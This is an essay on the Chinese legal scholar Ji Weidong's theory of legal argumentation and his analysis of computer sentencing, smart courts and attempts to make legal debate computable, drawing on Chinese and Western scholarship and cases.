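# Ji Weidong on legal argumentation and legal reasoning in the age of AI

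## Ji Weidong's theory of legal argumentation before AI, 1993–2018

Legal argumentation (法律议论) is the exchange of claims, reasons and objections through which parties, lawyers and judges seek a decision that others can accept. Ji Weidong (季卫东), a Chinese sociologist of law, has built a theory of legal justification on it. Legal justification means the reasons that make a decision acceptable, as distinct from the process that produced it. A judge who reaches a sound result on a hunch, or by copying an earlier judgment, must still explain it to the losing party. Ji later applied this distinction to software. Even if a program reaches the same verdicts as a court, whether it can justify any of them is a separate question. He approached that question with ideas from his earlier work on human courts.

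Ji took his first law degree at Peking University in 1983, then a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University, according to *Ji Weidong*, his official biography from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He taught at Kobe University from 1996 to 2008 and was dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's law school from 2008 to 2018. He still works there, heading an institute for socio-legal studies and directing a centre for AI governance and law. His fields are the sociology of law, comparative law and digital law. He remarked on sentencing by computer as early as 1993, but judging by the titles of his work from his Kobe years, he had other interests then. He wrote a 2004 book on the significance of legal procedures and a discussion paper on how much room judges have to choose, *Space of Choice and Judicial Discretion in China* (2004).

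### The legal syllogism

In the traditional picture, a judge applies a rule by syllogism. The legal rule is the major premise, the facts the judge has found are the minor premise, and the decision follows by logic. Suppose the law treats theft from a financial institution as a more serious crime than ordinary theft, and a man steals from a bank's vault. The vault is plainly part of a financial institution, so he has committed the more serious crime. *中国法律论证学的语用转向* (Niu 牛 and Xiong 熊 2024), a history of the study of legal argument in China, gives the German theorist Robert Alexy's notation for this step: (∀x)(Tx → ORx); Ta; therefore ORa. T stands for the conditions the rule lays down, R for the legal consequence, O for "it ought to be that", and a for the defendant.

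*论法律解释中的法律论证* (Lu 卢, 2023) introduces the problem of legal interpretation (法律解释), the work of establishing what a rule means so that a court can apply it to the facts. One of its examples is the case of Xu Ting, who stole from a cash machine rather than a vault. Xu committed the more serious crime if a cash machine counts as a "financial institution", and ordinary theft if it does not. Both deductions are valid, so a court cannot choose between them by logic alone.

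Lu's other examples include the case of Yu Huan, who stabbed several people and pleaded self-defence. The defence applies only while an attack on someone's lawful interests is going on. If "going on" refers to the moment Yu used the knife, the charge of intentional injury may stand. If it covers the whole time he and his mother were unlawfully detained, he may have acted in self-defence.

Ji states his theory most clearly in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argumentation in the Era of Artificial Intelligence", 2019). He argues there that a decision has the same legitimacy as the rule behind it as long as logic yields a single right answer. If logic yields several, the decision can no longer draw its legitimacy directly from the legal system, and the judge needs another reason to prefer one answer over the others. Ji notes that the Japanese jurist Saburo Kurusu had seen this possibility by the early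 1950s.

Niu and Xiong also find problems in the logic itself. Deduction carries truth from premises to conclusion, but a legal rule is valid or invalid, acceptable or unacceptable, rather than true or false. The court's facts depend on admissible evidence, which is weaker than truth in the logician's sense. Classical deduction is also monotonic, meaning that adding premises never overturns a valid conclusion, whereas a new premise can overturn a legal one. From "Yu stabbed a man" a court might infer that Yu is guilty, but the inference fails if we add the premise that he was lawfully defending himself. Niu and Xiong still think that legal argument needs logic, but they deny that logic is enough.

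### Deduction and preference

Ji defines his position against two views of interpretation that he regards as extremes. In one, rules and strict logic control the whole process, and the judge is a kind of machine. Zhou 周 (2014), in *刑法解释方法位阶性的质疑*, traces this ambition back to Montesquieu, whose judge is only the mouth that pronounces the law, and Anselm Feuerbach, who drafted the Bavarian criminal code of 1813 and wanted to forbid judges to interpret it. The legal theorist Shu Guoying, whom Ji cites, calls it a dream of law as a system of axioms. Shu 舒 (2005), in *寻访法学的问题立场*, compares it to Mendeleev's periodic table: if jurists could fix the place and weight of every legal concept, a judge would only have to look up the answer.

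On the opposite view, interpretation expresses the judge's preferences, the ideology of the state or the political interests of the ruling group. Ji attributes this view to critical legal studies, a radical American movement that grew up after 1970. He had already encountered the movement in a Chinese debate. The political theorist Cui Zhiyuan drew on it to argue for "economic democracy", then turned to American legal realism, an older school that stressed the role of chance in judging. In *亦論制度的創新、移植以及自組織性*, Ji 季 (1996) objected that the realists differed among themselves. Jerome Frank doubted rules and even facts, much as the critical movement did, while Karl Llewellyn's moderate wing stayed close to mainstream liberal jurisprudence. One can therefore accept that rules leave judges a choice without concluding that their choice is determined by politics.

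Some evidence supports the preference view. Zhou observes that judges in criminal cases usually decide the result first and then pick a method of interpretation to justify it. This describes how judges reach decisions, but the reasons they give afterwards may still be good, and Zhou asks for reasons that fit the ordinary meaning of the words and that the public can accept.

Ji's account of the mechanical view is less fair to the people he says hold it. He includes Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who developed the "pure theory of law", but Kelsen described a legal norm as a frame within which a judge may choose among several permissible decisions. Kelsen excluded that choice from legal science. Li 李 (2015), in *宪法教义学反思*, explains that he assigned value judgments to legal politics, and that later doctrinal scholars took them back as part of their own work. Wang 王 (2024), in *结果导向的法律解释及其控制*,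 likewise reports that doctrinal scholarship has given up searching for an objective meaning in the text and now looks for a suitable solution in light of the law's function. Ji concedes that most theories are compromises between the extremes. He was already looking for a "third road" in the subtitle of a 1998 article, and his theory differs from the other compromises in where he thinks justification comes from.

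### Justification through debate

In Ji's theory, a judgment's justification comes from debate under fair procedure. The court sorts out the points in dispute, and the parties then compete to persuade on fair terms. Ji describes this as a change from calculating with legal concepts to a "calculus of consent", a phrase he takes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. A judgment counts as justified when no questions or objections remain. The people whose assent matters form a "universal audience", an idea familiar from the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who used the term to mean all reasonable people.

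For the structure of such a debate Ji turns to the Japanese legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue, from whom he takes four features:

- Only claims and judgments that someone disputes need an argument.
- The argument is addressed only to people who hold a different opinion.
- People who disagree must explain why.
- Either side may appeal to ideas that both accept, so an overlap between their views can justify a decision.

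An imagined version of Yu Huan's trial shows how these work together. Nobody has to prove that Yu held a knife, because nobody denies it. The defence addresses its case to the prosecutor, who thinks that "going on" means the moment of the stabbing. Suppose both accept that self-defence protects personal liberty as well as life. The defence can then argue that the attack on Yu's liberty lasted as long as the detention did. The prosecutor can disagree but must give a reason, perhaps that nobody was in immediate danger when Yu struck. The two sides are then debating a narrower question, which they reached from a shared premise.

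The drawback is that justification depends on who is arguing and what they happen to agree on. Ji accepts this, and says that justification rests on a particular context or history instead of on a universal logical form. This is hard to reconcile with the universal audience, which is supposed to reach beyond any particular courtroom. He also links this way of justifying decisions with majority voting, which is a weaker test than the absence of objections because it normally leaves a minority unconvinced. Ji mentions both tests in the same passage without saying which should prevail.

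### The complete world and the unbounded environment

Interpretation and argumentation coexist in Ji's account of law. Interpretation seeks a "complete world", a closed system in which every question has an answer if one reads the rules well enough. Argumentation creates an "unbounded environment", in which parties bring their own stories about what happened and why it matters. These stories connect facts and values in new ways, and some of the results are absorbed into the rules, which then shape the next dispute. Ji tries to avoid relativism by holding that everything in this environment is open to discussion and proof as well as to doubt.

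Ji uses the contrast to distinguish his view from those of two American theorists who also rejected mechanical deduction. Ronald Dworkin held that judges interpret creatively, looking for the reading that shows the law in its best light. In Ji's view, this still amounts to reporting the purpose of a legal system that Dworkin believes has no gaps, and the reading must still pass a test of "integrity", or coherence with the whole. Stanley Fish, a literary scholar, located meaning in readers' strategies rather than in the text. But Fish thought that members of an "interpretive community" share their strategies, which makes the result public and objective among them. Ji thinks both theories lead to one correct answer. He thinks a legal community is held together by a web of meaning that grows out of repeated interaction between norms and practice, and that lawyers can belong to the community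 without sharing a strategy.

Ji draws the line between interpretation and argumentation too sharply. Dworkin called law an argumentative practice, and Fish, who argued with Dworkin for years, did not believe in right answers that hold outside a community. *论作为说理方式的法律解释*, "On Legal Interpretation as a Way of Reasoning", goes further and treats interpretation as a practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which the interpreter has to weigh wording, history and purpose as reasons for or against a reading. If that is right, much of what Ji calls argumentation already happens within interpretation. He would still differ from Dworkin on one point, because Ji's test, applied strictly, does not let him call a decision wrong when everyone accepts it, as Dworkin can.

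### A research programme and a court directive

Ji proposed legal argumentation as a research programme for the sociology of law in an article in China Legal Science (2015, issue 6). Its title, 法律议论的社会科学研究新范式, means "a new paradigm for the social-scientific study of legal argumentation", and the journal printed it beside papers on social science in the courts and on empirical legal research. Chinese legal scholars disagreed over method at the time. Doctrinal scholars started from the legal rules, while their opponents wanted to study law with the tools of sociology and economics. Song 宋, in *面对社科法学挑战的法教义学*, recommends a division of labour in which doctrine is at the centre and absorbs the findings of empirical researchers.

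Both camps can study argumentation. A scholar can ask whether a reason offered in court is a good one, and can also observe who offered it, who answered and whether the answer changed the outcome. Ji gives sociologists the ambitious task of analysing the subjective factors that influence legal judgment, to help make its results more certain, coherent and predictable. But a researcher who discovered that judges are harsher before lunch would have found a cause of their sentences, not a reason for them, even if the discovery improved prediction. Ji himself invokes Wittgenstein's distinction between reasons and causes, which implies that better prediction does not help a court justify its decisions.

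In June 2018 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, gave Ji new material when it issued guidance telling judges to explain their decisions more fully. Cao (2018), in *Top court directs judges nationwide to improve quality of written verdicts*, reported that judges were to say which law they had applied and why they had dismissed evidence, above all where a defendant faced the death penalty. The court also wanted fuller reasons in appeals, retrials, complex cases and new kinds of dispute.

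China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* (2019) describes what the court was trying to change. Some judges copied old judgments and changed little except the names and sums of money. Many judgments ran to two or three pages, mostly extracts from the pleadings and a list of evidence, with the judge's own view in a single paragraph at the end. Judges who did give a reason sometimes did not explain why other, equally obvious reasons had failed. By Inoue's standard this last fault is the serious one, because the judge has not answered the people who disagree with the judgment.

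Many judges wrote so little because they thought that a fair outcome needed no detailed reasons, and that a longer text only gave the parties and the appeal court more mistakes to find. They confused producing a decision with justifying it. The guidance favored fuller reasons, which were supposed to make judgments more acceptable to the parties and the public. China Justice Observer doubted whether judges with heavy caseloads would find the time to write them.

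Ji's *Legal Argumentation and the Principle of Mutual Recognition in China* (2018) uses the guidance to study how Chinese courts interpret the law and communicate with the parties, and where they could do better. It examines Chinese legal argument in terms of both the good (what is worth pursuing) and the right (what justice requires). Ji finds two ideas in the Chinese tradition that he thinks can contribute to a dialogue with theories of legal reasoning from elsewhere: "reciprocal justice", and argument aimed at mutual recognition between participants. The article thus extends his theory from how debate justifies a decision to what Chinese parties seek when they argue. A written judgment can only partly serve that purpose, because it comes at the end, from one speaker, and can answer objections only if the parties had a real chance to raise them.

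### Mistaken and forced agreement

The main objection is that people can agree and be wrong, or agree because they have no choice. If both sides accept a faulty laboratory report, nobody contests the facts, and under Inoue's rules nobody even has to argue for them. The resulting conviction passes Ji's test. His best answer is that every question stays open to doubt. A new objection, raised on appeal or at retrial, removes the justification that came from nobody objecting. Errors can then be corrected, but this does little for a defendant if nobody notices the mistake, and it leaves out people who are affected by the decision but had no part in the case.

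Forced agreement is a harder problem because it looks the same as real agreement from the outside. A party may stop objecting out of fear, or because the money for a lawyer has run out. Even requiring objectors to give reasons, which is harmless between equals, disadvantages someone who cannot put a grievance into legal language. Ji can appeal to his procedural conditions, under which silence counts as agreement only if it follows a debate in which both sides had a fair hearing before a neutral judge. But then someone has to define a fair hearing. If that standard depends on agreement, the powerful may have dictated that agreement too. If it does not, at least one part of legal justification rests on something other than consent.

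Ji does not try to escape this circle. He holds that norms and practice keep revising each other, and this presumably applies to the rules of procedure too. His position is tenable, but it needs a weaker test than the one he states, because most trials end with a loser who still objects. The requirement that objectors give reasons suggests that a decision is justified when it has answered every reason the loser had a fair chance to raise, even if the loser is not persuaded.

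## Computer sentencing and smart courts in China, 2004–2018

In 2003 the Zichuan District Court in Zibo, a city in Shandong province, began working with a Beijing software company on a program to calculate prison sentences. Liu 劉 and Liou 劉 describe the program in *刑事政策之量刑思辯*. The developers sorted more than 1,300 closed criminal cases into 11 types of crime, including theft, bribery and robbery, and turned the sentences into a sentencing tariff. In one case, which took three minutes in all, a man had wounded someone with a blade and then turned himself in. When the judge entered "caused injury", the program returned six months for intentional injury. When the judge added "surrendered", it took off 1.8 months, which left 4.2.

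This was a rule-based system, which applies legal rules that people have written into it, whereas a data-driven system learns patterns from past cases or other texts. Zichuan's rules came from past cases, but people had extracted them.

Sources differ on when the program was first used. Ji (2021), in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, says that Shandong began using it in 2006, and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government gives the same year. Liu and Liou put its first use in March 2004, and Ji's own footnote cites a Beijing newspaper report from May 2004. The foreign press covered the program in 2006, when a Reuters report carried by Oneindia (2006) on 13 September said that more Shandong courts would adopt the software. By then, according to International Business Times' *Justice at the Click of a Mouse in China*, the court had tested it for two years and used it in over 1,500 cases,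 and it covered about 100 crimes.

Ji's article appeared in English in February 2021, but it seems to be a version of a Chinese article he published in 2018. The two share a title, and the English one mentions no event after October 2017, so its warnings seem to concern the courts of 2017.

The court wanted the software because it did not trust its judges. Wang Hongmei, its chief judge, said the program would prevent abuses of discretion caused by corruption or poor training. AFP's *Software Does The Job Quicker For Chinese Judges* (2006) noted that many Chinese judges had no college education. Ji adds that the public had lost confidence in the courts over miscarriages of justice and "yin and yang" judgments, in which a true and a false version of the same verdict coexisted.

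Some Chinese newspapers called the program a farce and a sign of the court's laziness, and doubted that it would curb corruption. That doubt was reasonable, since the judge still chose what to enter, and a bribed judge could record a surrender that never happened. Abroad, Thomas (2006), in *Chinese computers to decide death sentences*, compared the news to Orwell and Huxley. This was an exaggeration, since according to AFP the program gave advice and judges could still set their own sentences.

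### An old ambition

Ji had imagined such a program in 1993, in an article on the significance of legal procedures. China's old criminal codes, he wrote, left judges almost no range in sentencing, and if computers had existed then, people might have designed software to sentence automatically. He was criticizing the codes for going further than Western law to prevent arbitrary judgments and thereby suppressing choice, which he regards as the value of legal procedure. When Zichuan's software appeared, he thought this tradition helped explain why it caught on in China.

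The explanation is only partly convincing. The United States had no such tradition, yet Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 to reduce differences between sentences for similar crimes. Ji replies that the resulting guidelines are more like a manual on using discretion, leave room for policy and are subject to constitutional review. That description fits the guidelines better after 2005, when the US Supreme Court made them advisory. Distrust of judges may be enough to explain both reforms.

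It is also unclear how much argument about sentences the software could have replaced. Yu (2008), in *Sentencing and computation of punishment*, complained that Chinese courts handled sentencing as part of the proceedings on guilt. The Supreme People's Court introduced a relatively independent sentencing procedure and common sentencing standards nationwide only in October 2010.

### What the software leaves out

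Ji's main technical objection is that software cannot properly represent meta-rules, the rules that decide which of several valid rules or values takes priority when they conflict. He accepts that it can work through a syllogism and measure how closely a case resembles earlier ones. But if the victim of a stabbing forgives the attacker while the city is trying to deter knife crime, the two considerations have to be weighed against each other. A program can assign a number to each, but whoever chose the numbers has already decided which matters more, and the judge may have good reason to decide differently in this case.

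This claim is too strong if it covers all software. Programmers can easily encode some meta-rules, such as the rule that a specific provision overrides a general one. Ranking values is harder because people disagree about the ranking. Ji made meta-rules a starting point of his 2019 plan for computing legal argument, so he cannot have thought the obstacle was permanent.

He also objects that standard sentences leave out local knowledge and context, including tacit knowledge, which a judge has but cannot fully put into words. Shuai 帅 (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, gives the example of later court tools that recognised a surrender if the file said the suspect "voluntarily" turned himself in, but could miss it if the file said he ran to the police station after his sister scolded him. Language models can read such a sentence, so that failure was a limit of the earlier tools. But any program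 that relies on the file still misses what a judge notices in the courtroom and nobody writes down.

Chinese law made the task harder. Ji writes that statutes are often short and slogan-like, express a duty sometimes as "should" and sometimes as "must", and leave important words such as "reasonable" undefined. Local and departmental regulations contradict one another. Software built on this material would need constant revision, and one neglected definition could spread errors through the whole system. He also feared that encoding the law at this stage would stop lawyers from improving their methods of interpretation.

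The data were also poor. Ji cites a 2015 survey by a Shanghai court in which about 62% of judges said that staff did not enter case information accurately enough. Zuo 左 (2019), in *热与冷*, points out that courts published too few of their judgments in official-misconduct and administrative cases, and did not publish the judges' deliberations at all. A program trained on published judgments therefore has much less information about courts' reasons than about their decisions.

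Ji still strongly supports software that helps judges search for material and avoid omissions, and he credits the Zichuan project with encouraging judges to use professional legal language. He objects when judges must base their decisions on the software's output or when the software writes the judgment itself. In October 2017 he discussed this with engineers and lawyers at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, and he reports that everyone thought robot judges impossible in the foreseeable future. That forecast is the weakest part of his case. His argument about what happens when judges rely on software does not depend on the forecast, and it becomes more pressing as the software improves.

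### From draft judgment to algorithmic dictatorship

From 2016 the Supreme People's Court promoted the smart court (智慧法院), its programme for running courts with digital records, data analysis and AI tools. Much of this was ordinary administration, and Ji warns against equating smart courts with trial by AI. One Shanghai court launched a system in 2012 with 35 parts, for tasks such as filing cases and holding remote hearings. But at the end of 2016 Beijing's high court introduced a system that people called the "robot judge", and some local courts began to promote automatically generated judgments.

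In June 2017 the Communist Party's committee for legal affairs sent more than a dozen scholars to inspect judicial reforms in Shanghai, Nanjing and Guiyang. Ji writes that attention had shifted from reforming institutions to showing off technology. Courts were coming to resemble workshops, with judges on the assembly line. Many trials ended in what he calls a joint decision by the judge and the computer engineer.

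Ji's argument starts from a modest use of software, in which a program drafts a judgment and the judge is supposed to review and correct it. But caseloads were growing by more than 10% a year, the law sets strict time limits for trials, and people are prone to inertia, so Ji expects that judges will eventually rely heavily on the drafts. Once this is common, he argues, "algorithmic dictatorship" (算法独裁) is unavoidable, by which he means that software settles cases in practice and debate in court no longer matters.

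It then becomes unclear who is responsible. The judge signs a decision that a software company helped to make, and can blame the program if the decision is wrong. The company is not a judge and has no duty to answer the parties. Ji concedes that software can also record every step of a case, which makes it harder to hide who did what. But a record that a judge clicked "approve" does not show whether the judge thought about the case.

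Ji calls big data and AI a potential "guillotine" for argument in court, because lawyers have little reason to argue if the result depends on the software. He also expects appeals to lose much of their meaning. He does not explain why, but an appeal court that consulted the same program would probably get the same answer. Old mistakes would become permanent, and courts would stop discovering new rights and rules through individual cases.

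### Subjectivity inside the algorithm

Courts adopted these tools to remove the judge's subjectivity. In Ji's account, judges and parties hoped that technology would make the "black box" of discretion transparent. But he describes the algorithm as a black box too, one that can inherit the prejudices of earlier judges and magnify them without the parties being able to see it.

Zichuan's tariff shows how this happens. Somebody decided that surrendering would take 1.8 months off a six-month sentence, and the figure came from cases that judges had decided with the discretion the court distrusted. When the program sets the reduction, nobody in the courtroom can justify it to the defendant, who could at least have asked a judge why surrender counted for so little.

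However, a court could publish a tariff like Zichuan's so that lawyers could argue about it, and a published tariff is arguably less opaque than a judge's mood. The paradox is more serious for data-driven systems such as Shanghai's "206", a criminal-justice tool. Wu and Lin (2026) studied it in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, using data from the city's prosecutors. The tool weighs more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. The companies that supply the technology treat the algorithms as trade secrets.

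If Ji is right, the judge's position is at risk. Judges have independence, secure jobs and final authority to decide the law. Ji justifies these privileges by the strict selection of judges, by open trials, and by the adversarial debate that precedes each decision. A judge who approves drafts keeps the privileges without doing the work that justified them. The legal profession as a whole is also at risk if its authority rests on knowing the rules and finding the right precedent, because software can do the same work. Its authority would be better based on the ability to argue a case and answer objections, and Ji asks how procedure, debate and consensus can become stronger in an age of AI.

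But Ji compares the software with a judge who answers objections, and many litigants never had such a judge. The judges who copied old judgments and changed the names didn't answer objections either, and no algorithm had made them copy. For a party before a corrupt or badly trained judge, a consistent tariff might be an improvement even if nobody could fully justify it.

### The defenders' case

The systems' supporters start from that party's situation. Cui (2017), then president of Shanghai's high court, whose staff developed the 206 system, argued for the technology in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*. Shuai reports that the 206 system checked evidence against standards for 71 common crimes and warned of gaps, and that its sentencing model for theft drew on 300,000 cases. Such tools could pass on senior judges' experience to junior ones.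 Liu and Liou, who prefer human judges, grant that a program takes no gifts and does no favors for friends. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, which summarizes a survey of about 1,000 internet users and interviews with over 100 people seeking legal aid, reports that technology was helping courts with their backlogs and giving litigants cheaper options.

Zuo also cites American research on more than 150,000 felony cases, in which an algorithm made better predictions than judges deciding whom to release. This is good evidence that judges make avoidable errors. It does not answer Ji's objection, because a defendant who stays in jail is owed a reason as well as an accurate prediction. But the research does show that insisting on human judgment has a downside, and Ji never estimates how large it is.

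### How far judges followed the tools

Ji warns of algorithmic dictatorship and predicts that judges will come to rely on software, but he does not measure whether they did. Early evidence suggests that many judges were not using the official tools when he wrote. Judges in one city told Zuo that their official tool for finding similar cases returned poor matches, drew on too few provinces and had gaps of several years. Many used commercial search engines instead. Some judges in Jiangsu's lower courts said they did not use the province's smart trial system at all. Zuo concluded that China had almost no working tools for predicting judgments.

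Shuai describes software that warned judges when their decision differed markedly from 85% of similar cases in the same court and the courts above it. If the judge persisted, the system sent the decision to the head of the division for discussion. In some places, a judgment that strayed too far could not proceed to the next stage. Shuai argues that judges will tend to change their decision because that is easier. Shuai infers this from judges' incentives and does not count changed judgments, but the argument identifies a stronger pressure than the inertia in Ji's account, because a judge may follow the program when a superior is watching. Fan 樊 (2025), in *被敞视的法官*, likewise finds that digital systems expose judges to constant supervision and push them towards formal uniformity.

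The best figures come from Wu and Lin's study of the 206 system. Judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it, and cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. The acceptance rate may have been higher because judges deferred to the software, because the software helped prosecutors predict what judges would do anyway, or because prosecutors used it in easier cases. Judges still rejected almost a quarter of the recommendations made with AI support, so the software did not dictate sentences.

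Wu and Lin found clearer signs of reliance among the prosecutors, who had difficulty departing from a number once they had seen it. A prosecutor may also show the prediction to a suspect and offer the lower end of the range in return for a guilty plea. Defendants now admit guilt in exchange for leniency in 87% of criminal cases in China, so the software can affect the outcome before any debate in court begins. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. Ji focused on the danger of judges using the software, but here the suspect may already have given up the chance to argue by the time a judge reads the file. Wu and Lin propose giving the defence access to the tools and requiring judges to form an opinion before they consult them.

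## The 2019 plan for making legal argumentation computable

Ji warned about algorithmic dictatorship, but in "Legal Argumentation in the Era of Artificial Intelligence" (2019) he also asked whether a machine could simulate a courtroom debate, or even improve it. He thought this could partly succeed if lawyers first wrote down what they usually take for granted: their stock arguments, the rules for choosing between them and the weight they give each value.

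### Deduction, comparison and pattern-finding

Rule-based programs suit deduction. Ji's examples include a 1986 program that put the British Nationality Act into Prolog, a programming language for logical inference, so that users could query it about citizenship. A lawyer can trace every step of such a program to a rule. But in the case of Xu Ting, the man who stole from a cash machine, a program could deduce his crime only after somebody had specified whether a cash machine is a "financial institution".

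For case law, Ji's example is HYPO, a 1980s program for American trade-secrets law. He says it searches for past cases with the same disputed points or keywords and can weight their strength or weakness along various "dimensions". These are legally relevant aspects, such as how many outsiders the owner told about the secret. Bench-Capon writes in *HYPO'S Legacy* that HYPO had 13 dimensions and only 33 cases.

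*Compare and Contrast*, by HYPO's designers Ashley and Rissland (1987), demonstrates the program on a dispute over a power pack for automatic doors. Crown Industries accused a competitor, Kawneer, of stealing the design, but Crown had itself disclosed the design to a few outsiders. For Kawneer, HYPO cited Midland-Ross, a case in which the owner of a secret lost after disclosing it. For Crown, it replied that the owner in Midland-Ross had told 100 outsiders, far more than Crown had, and that the owner in another case, Data General, had won after telling 6,000. For Kawneer, it then answered that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret, while Crown's outsiders had not.

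This is a small debate, with a claim, an objection and a reply. Ashley and Rissland thought that such disputes seldom have one right answer, so HYPO produced the best arguments for each side and left the decision open. In *Waiting on Weighting* (1988), they also describe putting off assigning weights for as long as possible. HYPO treats one precedent as closer than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other does, and at least one more. Bench-Capon gives an example in which one precedent shares three dimensions with the new case and another shares two. A program that added up points would rank one above the other, but HYPO treats neither as closer, because the two dimensions are not among the three.

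In data-driven systems that use deep learning, Ji writes, the program finds the relevant features in the data by itself and may reveal patterns that nobody had noticed, but it is harder for people to predict, understand and check. He adds that statistics can correct one judge's bias but may preserve a bias that the whole judicial system shares.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, his presidential address to a conference in the field, the Dutch researcher Bart Verheij (2019) imagined a machine with one button that always returns "guilty". It would be right in 91 out of 100 Dutch criminal cases, but it would give no defendant a reason. He also recalled a 1993 experiment in which Bench-Capon trained a neural network on invented welfare cases, where women qualified for the benefit at 60 and men at 65. The network decided most cases correctly, so checking only its verdicts would not have revealed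 that it had learned a gap between the sexes of about 15 years instead of five.

### Common sense and meaning

Ji names two obstacles to computing legal argument. One is the frame problem, which he traces to a lack of common sense. Without a way to pick out what matters, a program given an open-ended question has to consider every possibility and never finishes. In Yu Huan's self-defence case, anybody can see that a locked door matters and the colour of the walls does not. For a program, someone has to write that down, and Ji thought the task of writing down all such knowledge would never end.

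This is harder in law because relevant similarities are often not obvious. Bench-Capon mentions a famous line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as similar to a car because all of them were dangerous without looking it. HYPO could handle such comparisons because its designers had already solved the frame problem for its small field by choosing the dimensions in advance.

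The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990, is the problem of how symbols get their meaning. A program can store the statement that a cash machine belongs to a bank and define "bank" in other words, but those words are only more symbols, and the definitions never connect them to an actual cash machine. Ji concluded that the AI of 2019 could help with single, fairly simple inference tasks but could not take part in legal argumentation, which is changeable, emotional and creative. Verheij told his audience not to believe that machines had nearly enough common sense. Large language models have since reopened both questions.

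The catalogue of legal arguments in Ji's plan would ease the frame problem because it lists considerations worth checking. It would do little for symbol grounding, since the catalogue itself consists of symbols. For symbol grounding, he relied on future progress in deep learning, which would draw on images, observations and records of behaviour as well as language.

### A protocol for debate

The plan starts with what Ji calls a communication protocol, a fixed set of moves that the parties can make. He builds each move on a scheme by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who thought logicians should learn from how lawyers argue. *法律论证人工智能研究的非形式逻辑转向* (Wei 魏 2022), a survey of AI research on legal argument, lists the scheme's six elements: claim, grounds, warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal. In Yu's defence, the claim is that he acted lawfully, and the grounds are that his captors were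 still holding him. The warrant is the rule that people may resist an attack while it lasts, and the criminal code provides the backing. "Presumably" would be a qualifier. The rebuttal is that the attack had already ended.

Ji connects such steps into a dispute using the Pleadings Game, a model of the pretrial stage of a civil case. In *The Pleadings Game*, Gordon based the model on Robert Alexy's theory of legal argument. A party can make a claim, concede or deny one, put forward a rule, argue from it, rebut an argument or withdraw. In Gordon's example, Smith claims a valid security interest in a ship because he has possession of it. Jones concedes that the ship is collateral but cites another rule that requires a filing for an interest in a ship. The two can then argue about whether each rule is valid and which takes priority.

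As in Ji's theory, once Jones has conceded that the ship is collateral, Smith does not have to prove it. If no issues remain when the game ends, the program can work out whether Smith's claim follows from what the parties have accepted. Otherwise the case goes to trial, and the difficult part, deciding the open issues, is left to a court. *Gordon's Pleadings Game*, a set of lecture slides, accordingly describes the game's purpose as identifying what the parties disagree about more than modelling legal justification.

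Wei also criticizes older computer models of argument for accepting any argument that nobody attacks, when lawyers still have to ask whether the evidence is credible. Ji's theory has the same weakness, as the example of the faulty laboratory report showed. Wei recommends attaching standard questions to each common type of argument. For an expert's opinion, these include whether the expert is reliable, works in the right field and has evidence for the view. A program could contribute to the debate by raising such questions even when the opposing lawyer does not.

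### Struck's catalogue and the rules of estoppel

Ji turns to legal topics (法律论题), the stock points from which lawyers build a case, for the content of the parties' moves. He uses a catalogue of 64 topics that the German jurist Gerhard Struck published in 1971. "Hear the other side" is number 7, and "nobody may be judge in his own case" is number 8. Number 14 is equal division in cases of doubt, and number 15 is drawing lots if the thing cannot be divided. Others are much vaguer, such as number 42, "proportion", or number 58, "interests".

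Ji suggests that the 64 topics are basically applications of eight principles by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller held that laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, stable and possible to obey, that they should not apply retroactively, and that officials should follow them. The topics fit these principles only loosely. In a footnote, Ji assigns just 26 of them to a principle, as examples, and some of the assignments are strange, such as placing "a single piece of evidence is no evidence" under generality. Other topics, such as the duty to compensate losses, concern what people owe each other and are hard to derive from Fuller's principles.

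The catalogue cannot settle a case alone, because its topics conflict. "Reliance deserves protection" (number 39) may favour one party and "economic interests" (number 61) the other. Hence Ji needs meta-rules to rank them. His most developed example is estoppel, the principle that a party may not contradict an earlier statement on which someone else has relied. Drawing on the Japanese scholar Teiichiro Nakano, he gives five meta-rules:

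- Estoppel should apply if the person who relied on the statement would lose more from the contradiction than the speaker would lose from being held to it.
- It should be weaker if the right in dispute especially needs to reflect the actual facts, rather than a balance between the parties.
- There is good reason to apply it if the contradiction would probably leave the other party without a legal remedy.
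- The reason grows stronger if the speaker kept to the earlier position for a long time.
- Even if the speaker would suffer a serious loss, the other party deserves protection when the speaker has an improper purpose or was grossly negligent.

Suppose an insurer tells an injured woman for two years that its policy covers her, and she lets the deadline for suing the driver pass. The insurer then says the policy never covered her. A program could compare the two losses, count the years and check the deadline, and all three results would favour the woman. A dispute over a child's parentage would be harder to compute if the facts mattered greatly but one side had relied on a false statement for decades. The second rule would weaken estoppel in that dispute and the fourth would strengthen it, and Ji gives no further rule for deciding between them.

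One could add such a rule, but it might conflict with another. Gordon's model handles this better than a fixed list because it lets the parties argue about priority at any level. The meta-rules are then useful as a list of reasons that each side must address, but someone still has to decide which reason is better.

### Hirata's value function

A value function is a formula meant to represent how several values are weighed in a legal decision. Ji takes the idea from Hayato Hirata, a Japanese scholar who began working on it with mathematicians in 2006. Hirata treats a legal value judgment as a function of two variables, the lawyer and the legal environment. The function has "operators", which are legal principles that express the basic values of a type of trial. The four operators for civil trials are justice, impartiality, speed and economy. Each operator scores the options by its own standard,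 and a final step combines the scores. If the standards conflict, the user has to rank them.

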